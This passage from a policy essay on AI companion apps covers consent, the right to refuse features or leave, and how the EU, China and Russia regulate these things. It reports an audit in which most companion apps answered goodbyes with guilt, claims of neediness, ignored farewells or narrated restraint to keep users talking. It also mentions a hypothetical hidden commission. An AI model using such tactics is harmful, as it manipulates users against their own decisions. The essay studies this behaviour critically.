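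Their reply is even stronger for AI companions, since no clinical diagnosis of dependence on one exists and the signs are milder in most people. Treating every attached user as incompetent would insult them and make it impossible for them to accept help. But someone can be competent to make a decision and still unable to carry it out. The man who keeps reinstalling the app understands his situation but lacks control, so more information will not help him much.

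Data protection law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, but that rule concerns the interface and does not help someone who feels that deleting the app means abandoning a friend. Winters and colleagues would at least prevent providers from inferring consent from continued use. A regulator could go a little further and treat repeated failed attempts to leave as evidence that consent has lapsed. The provider would then have to stop using features such as pleading or unprompted messages with that person, even if he had once agreed to them. It would not have to cut him off, which might hurt him more than the dependence does.

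### The stop-smoking coach

The smoker in case B, who asks his coaching app to use fear and guilt on him, gives unusually good consent. He chose the method, he understands its purpose, and nobody pressured him. His consent is also specific. The app may use guilt about his daughter to help him resist a cigarette, but not to sell him a premium subscription or, once he has stopped smoking, to make him drink less.

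He should also know whether the app keeps what he tells it about his family, and how harsh the messages can get. If he becomes depressed, the messages could do serious harm that neither he nor the provider had in mind when he signed up. His original request would then be no defence under Article 5, which has no general exception for consent. A provider that saw the signs and carried on would have a weak defence. Calling the coach therapy would not help the provider unless the coach was part of medical treatment that met medical standards.

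Consent is hardest to judge when a smoker who asked for photographs of diseased lungs receives one during a craving and types "stop sending me these". Taken at face value, he has withdrawn his consent, but he asked for the photographs because he expected to resist them at such moments.

### Advance commitments

Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while the Sirens sang. The case for honouring one is that the person chose it calmly, anticipating the moment of weakness. But the later self is also a person, who has to bear the discomfort and may know something the earlier self did not. For example, a smoker who types "stop" may be having a craving, or he may have just heard that his father has lung cancer.

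Binding commitments can help people change their behavior. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a urine test after six months. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who were not offered the account. If the offer helped only those who signed up, roughly a quarter of them passed because of it (3 / 11 ≈ 27%). Most smokers did not want to be bound, which is a reason to keep such schemes voluntary.

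Some commitments cannot be cancelled early. GAMSTOP, a British scheme, lets people bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot lift the bar before the minimum period ends. Few people find this oppressive, because someone who regrets it loses only the chance to gamble on those sites.

A chatbot could let users set rules in advance that override their later requests. A user might tell her companion chatbot not to talk to her after midnight, then beg it for ten more minutes at half past twelve. The provider should follow the earlier instruction, except to give her access to help in an emergency, because if this is a mistake she loses only one conversation. If she instead told the companion never to let her leave, however much she asked, the provider should ignore that instruction. Both instructions ask the chatbot to override her later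 wishes, but the provider profits from the second, and following it by mistake could take up months of her time.

The coach falls between these examples. It seems reasonable to let it send one more message after the man says "stop", if he agreed to that beforehand, and then ask whether he wants to end the arrangement or only pause it. Ignoring his request for a week would go too far. Unlike a block on gambling websites, the coach works on his emotions every time it overrides his request, and the provider can't tell from the word "stop" alone whether he has a craving or a good reason for stopping.

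### Three positions on whether consent is enough

A libertarian would say that an informed adult's consent always suffices. People may box, climb mountains and give their savings to a church, so they may also choose a companion that flatters them and pleads when they log off. This position respects adults' choices and explains why most people do not object to case B. It would not permit the hidden commission in case C, because the shopper never agreed to it. But it is least convincing for users who agreed under the companion's influence or have tried to leave and failed, since their consent is most often doubtful. It also ignores harm to people other than the user, which Article 5 covers. A man who consents to a chatbot that feeds his jealousy cannot consent on his wife's behalf to the harm it may cause her.

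On the opposite view, consent never makes manipulation permissible, because manipulation damages the judgment that consent relies on. Employment law similarly prevents workers from waiving the minimum wage, since employers would otherwise make everybody waive it. That is a good reason not to let companion apps demand a waiver at sign-up. As a general rule, however, ignoring consent would be too broad. It would forbid the language app and perhaps the coach, although both help people do what they have decided to do, and it would treat competent adults as unable to judge a method they understand.

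Under the third position, consent is valid only if it is specific, renewed when circumstances change, and easy to withdraw. This permits the coach for as long as the man still wants it. It would permit a companion that pleads only if the user had chosen the pleading separately and could turn it off, and probably few people would choose it. The main drawback is that every request for consent interrupts the user, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Legislators should therefore reserve them for the features with the strongest evidence of risk, such as simulated affection.

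In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the Fudan University researcher 辛艳艳 (2026) compares China's draft Measures with the first companion laws in New York and California. In this account, the American laws let users decide the form and direction of the relationship and bear the consequences, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and aims to build social values into the product. The description of the American approach no longer fits New York's newer law as it applies to minors, but that law still lets adults decide for themselves.

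The third position is the most defensible for adults, though it needs an upper limit. Except in proper medical treatment, a provider should not be able to rely on consent when a practice is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, such as a suicide attempt. Below that level, a ban that ignores consent would take the coach away from a man who gave informed consent to using it.

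## Refusing a feature and leaving a service

Someone who agreed to use an AI companion may later want less of it, or none at all, and their consent is worth little if they can't act on that wish. People can refuse an AI system in four ways:

1. They can decline the system altogether. A patient may want to book an appointment through a receptionist instead of the clinic's chatbot.
2. They can decline one feature. A man may keep his AI companion but turn off its memory or personalisation.
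3. They can pause. A student may put her companion away until her exams are over and expect to find her account unchanged afterwards.
4. They can leave for good, by closing the account, ending any subscription and having the provider delete their conversations.

A rule that protects one kind of refusal may be useless for another. A "delete account" button doesn't help a man who wants to keep using his AI companion but turn off its memory. Nor would a memory setting help a patient who wants to talk to a person instead of an AI.

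### Equivalent service, penalties and obstruction

People can really refuse a feature only if they still get an equivalent service, without penalty or obstruction. Equivalence matters most when people can't do without the service. If a clinic's chatbot takes two minutes and its telephone queue takes three hours, a patient with a job can hardly refuse the chatbot. Few people need a companion app that much, so its provider owes little to those who never sign up.

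When a user turns off a feature, some loss is unavoidable. If she turns off an AI companion's memory, it can no longer ask how her sister's operation went. But if the provider also cuts her allowance from 100 messages a day to 20, it is punishing her for the choice. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, makes a similar distinction. Under one of its recitals, people who refuse to let a platform combine their data may get a worse service only if the missing data directly causes the drop in quality.

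A penalty need not involve money. Many apps count how many days in a row someone has used them. A student who stops using one during her exams and loses a 200-day streak is penalized for pausing, which may discourage her from doing so again.

Making it even slightly harder to refuse can change what people choose. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the "reject" button from the first screen of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on a later screen. A chatbot can adapt its obstruction more than a banner can, because it can respond to each attempt to leave.

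### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps: Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish. A language model played the user, held a short conversation and then said goodbye, producing 1,200 farewells in all. The researchers identified six manipulative tactics in the replies:

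- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss, such as a photograph the companion has just taken
- claiming to need the user or to suffer from neglect
- pressing the user to explain why they are going
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, for example by narrating that the character grabs the user's arm

Five of the apps used these tactics, in about 37% of replies on average. Flourish, a wellness app, never did, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without such tactics. The audit doesn't show whether any provider chose the tactics or the models learned them in training.

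The researchers then ran four experiments with about 3,300 US adults. In the main one, people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a manipulative reply or a neutral one. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

The figure of 14 times is less alarming than it sounds, because people who received a neutral farewell had almost no reason to write anything more. Many who did reply were being polite or repeating that they had to go. The participants also had no long relationship with the chatbot, so the experiments don't show how the same words would affect someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

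The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially if the language was needy or coercive. A provider that learned this might drop the guilt trips but keep the hints about a photograph, which were very effective at prolonging conversations. A ban that covered only guilt would therefore miss some of the most effective tactics.

### China's right to a quick exit

China's Measures avoid this problem because they restrict any obstruction of the user's exit, whatever emotion it plays on. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must offer convenient ways to leave, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly stop the service and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The companion in case A, which begs its user to stay a few more minutes, would break this rule even if its pleas did her no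 harm.

Deciding what counts as asking to leave is difficult. A user who types "exit" is clearly asking to leave, but one who types "I should probably go to bed" may be hoping for another question. A workable interpretation would let the companion say goodnight once, without a new question, offer or appeal. If the goodbye suggests that the user may be about to harm themselves, the provider's separate duty to intervene should take priority.

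Users must also be able to copy and delete their chat history. A copy helps people who want to leave without losing years of conversations. It doesn't let them take the companion along, because another provider's model would respond differently to the same history.

### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The EU is considering a right to refuse particular features. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, services would have to let users disable features that traders designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee encouraging it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first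 EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

If a companion chatbot learned in training to plead with users, the wording on foreseeability would prevent its provider from escaping Article 17 just by showing that nobody intended it to plead. The dispute over "purposefully" in the AI Act would not arise here.

The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, video platforms, online shops, streaming services, booking sites and online games as the services covered. It does not mention chatbots, but the services listed are probably only examples, since Stanciuc says the law would apply to any trader targeting EU consumers. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) limits the new rules to commercial practices between businesses and consumers.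 That scope would include a companion app with subscriptions and ChatGPT when a consumer uses it at home, but probably not an assistant that an employer provides to its staff.

It is less certain which AI interactions count. Unprompted messages and pleas to stay when a user says goodbye are good candidates, because a provider can remove them without affecting the rest of the service. Simulated affection is a harder case, because it is the reason many people use AI companions. An option to turn it off would still suit someone who uses a general-purpose assistant for work and finds its warmth distracting. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 17, like Article 10, lets the Commission update the rules, so the Commission could settle some of these questions later.

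Adults would get no protection from addictive features until they used the switch. The clearest defaults in the proposal concern children's spending. Virtual currencies in games that children use would be off for minors until a parent approved them, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, and Stanciuc reports an outright ban on paid loot boxes, which contain random prizes, for under-18s. Neither measure would stop an AI companion from keeping a 15-year-old talking. The Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation* describes an earlier idea to switch addictive features off by default for minors. The Commission may have left that to the KIDS Act.

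The Digital Fairness Act would also protect other kinds of refusal. Consumers could cancel subscriptions online in a few clicks and would have a right to reach a human, which would protect those who decline a company's chatbot. The blacklist of deceptive designs includes repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and deliberately making it complicated to refuse. Sibony and colleagues add that Article 29 forbids any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules. A provider could not, for instance, offer the off switch and then have the companion beg the user to turn the feature back on. The rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

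### Who should have to change the setting

European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, thinks the off switch leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal, one of its policy advisers, reports that the Commission considered disabling attention-maximising features by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also reports that the Commission was considering this default in early 2025, along with a ban on particularly harmful features targeting children.

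Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners. Companies turned a reasonable right to refuse tracking into a series of annoying choices, and the public's irritation became an argument for weakening privacy law. The same could happen if every app buries its controls in a menu. The people who most need the switch may also be the least likely to look for it, since exhaustion, distress and loneliness affect how people respond to commercial pressure. Albert and colleagues also point out that companies have more power and information than users. An off switch does not remove that advantage or the incentive to prolong use, so a provider that loses one feature still has reason to look for another.

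There is still a good case for user choice. Consumer commissioner Michael McGrath describes the law's aim as "more choice and control for consumers". A pensioner may enjoy the message her AI companion sends each morning, and she shouldn't have to justify that to anybody. With an off switch, she can keep the messages, and a neighbour who can't stop checking for them can turn them off.

But a feature that starts switched off also leaves the choice with users. The two sides disagree about who should have to act, which matters because many people never change a setting. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons in a 2019 review of experiments on defaults. The average effect was roughly enough to raise the share of people who end up with an option from 50% to 75%, though it varied widely between studies. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues ran an experiment with 76 Netflix users on autoplay,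 which is normally on. Turning it off significantly shortened their sessions and reduced their daily viewing.

In a hypothetical example, 80 of every 100 users would rather their AI companion did not send unprompted messages, and 20 would like it to. Only one user in ten ever changes a setting.

| Starting position | Users who have the messages but don't want them | Users who want the messages but don't have them |
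|---|---|---|
| On | 72 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 18 |

Starting with the messages off gives far fewer people the wrong setting. If 80 of the 100 wanted the messages, the reverse would be true. The best default therefore depends on what users would choose if asked. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in to such features. This is weak evidence about everyone else, because people who already want a law are more likely to dislike the features.

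The default also affects what the provider tells users. If a profitable feature is off by default, the provider will advertise it to everyone, which will lead far more than one user in ten to turn it on. If it is on by default, the provider has no reason to tell users they can turn it off. This is another reason to keep a feature off by default whenever it works against a user's own decision to stop, such as a plea to stay when the user says goodbye.

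Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 could be unlawful manipulation even when a user can turn it off. The law should allow for that. For example, if an assistant hides its commission, the shopper has no reason to look for an off switch, and the provider should not be able to use the switch as a defence for the deception.

### Break reminders and time limits

Break reminders burden providers even less than an off switch does. China requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. Good evidence on their effect in chatbots is lacking, but studies of gambling and social media give little reason to expect that reminders help much.

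Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied online slot-machine players who saw a message after 1,000 games in a row. A plain message led 0.67% of them to stop. A version that told players how few people gamble for so long, and corrected common mistakes about luck, led about twice as many to stop (1.39%), but nearly 99% still carried on.

TikTok had a similar experience with teenagers. Internal documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024 describe a limit of 60 minutes a day that was on by default, but which a teenager could override by entering a passcode. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, so even a protective default may achieve very little if users can quickly dismiss it.

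Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. In a study of about 2,000 American smartphone users, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered some of them an app for setting daily limits. Having this option reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, although nobody had to set a limit. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use and may have been unusually keen to cut down. The result still supports letting chatbot users set their own pauses in advance.

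### The right to refuse in Russian law

The rules described so far mostly concern people who already use a product. Russian legal scholars have discussed a broader right not to use digital technology. Naumov (2024), in *The right to refuse digital technologies in the field of artificial intelligence*, proposes that the law should never presume a person's consent to digital interaction in the areas it covers. Consent would have to be explicit, informed and voluntary, and people could withdraw it at any time. Businesses and the state would have to offer a non-digital alternative.

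Naumov would limit the right to areas where a review by experts from several disciplines found a threat to people's interests, beginning with education. This limit makes the proposal more practical, because keeping a paper version of every service would be very expensive. But it also makes people's right to refuse depend on which areas the experts choose.

A report that Naumov helped to write in 2021 for Russia's presidential human rights council went further, asserting a right to refuse, without giving reasons, to deal with the state and society electronically. In a survey of experts published in early 2024, 54% thought the law should include a right to refuse digital technologies.

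Making refusal difficult can easily weaken such a right, as existing Russian law shows. Under a 2022 statute, people can refuse to have their biometric data collected and stored in the state's system, but Naumov objects that they must do so in writing and in person at a public services centre. Under a more generous law on debt collection, an automated caller must identify itself as a robot and let the debtor continue with a human, though Naumov thinks violations are still widespread.

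A bill in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, would let users forbid services to recommend AI-made content to them, according to the news outlet Moskva 24 (2026). If the Duma passes it, it will take effect on 1 September 2027. Such a right depends on labelling, because a service can filter out only the content it can recognise as AI-made. It would not help someone who wants to leave an AI companion, since a conversation that the user started is not a recommendation.

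A right to a non-digital alternative offers little in the case of AI companions in general. A clinic can keep a receptionist for patients who refuse its software, but no law can provide a friend to a lonely person who refuses an AI companion.

### When the provider ends the relationship

Sometimes a provider removes a feature that users want to keep. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Users complained that their companions had become cold or turned into somebody else, and De Freitas and colleagues found that many of them mourned the change as the loss of a partner. Luka restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change.

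Another companion app, Soulmate, closed completely in September 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, surveyed 58 of its users about the closure. Some were hardly affected, while others grieved as if a person had died. Some tried to recreate their companion on another app.

General-purpose assistants cause the same problem. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer style protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

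The law gives such users limited protection. A Chinese provider that ends a companion service must tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, publish a notice promptly. The rule does not appear to set a minimum notice period. It covers the end of a whole service, so it is doubtful whether it applied when Doubao and Qwen withdrew custom personas but kept the rest of their apps running.

In the EU, a 2019 directive on digital content covers changes to a service that people pay for or, in many cases, receive in exchange for their data. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the trader must give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer normally has 30 days to end the contract without charge. This remedy is sensible for someone whose music app has lost a feature, but odd for a user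 who is upset that her AI companion has changed, because it only lets her give up the companion entirely.

Requiring providers to keep every companion running would be excessive, because models are expensive to maintain and companies go bankrupt. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, ran out of money in late 2024, and the robots needed its servers to work. The company later released software that let owners run a robot without those servers. Other providers could plan for closure similarly, or at least let users export their conversations and their companion's character description.

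A longer notice period would also help. Two weeks is enough to download a file, but someone who has talked to a companion every night for two years may need a couple of months to use it less and see more of other people. The provider should not use that time to sell extra features or let the companion plead with users to save it.
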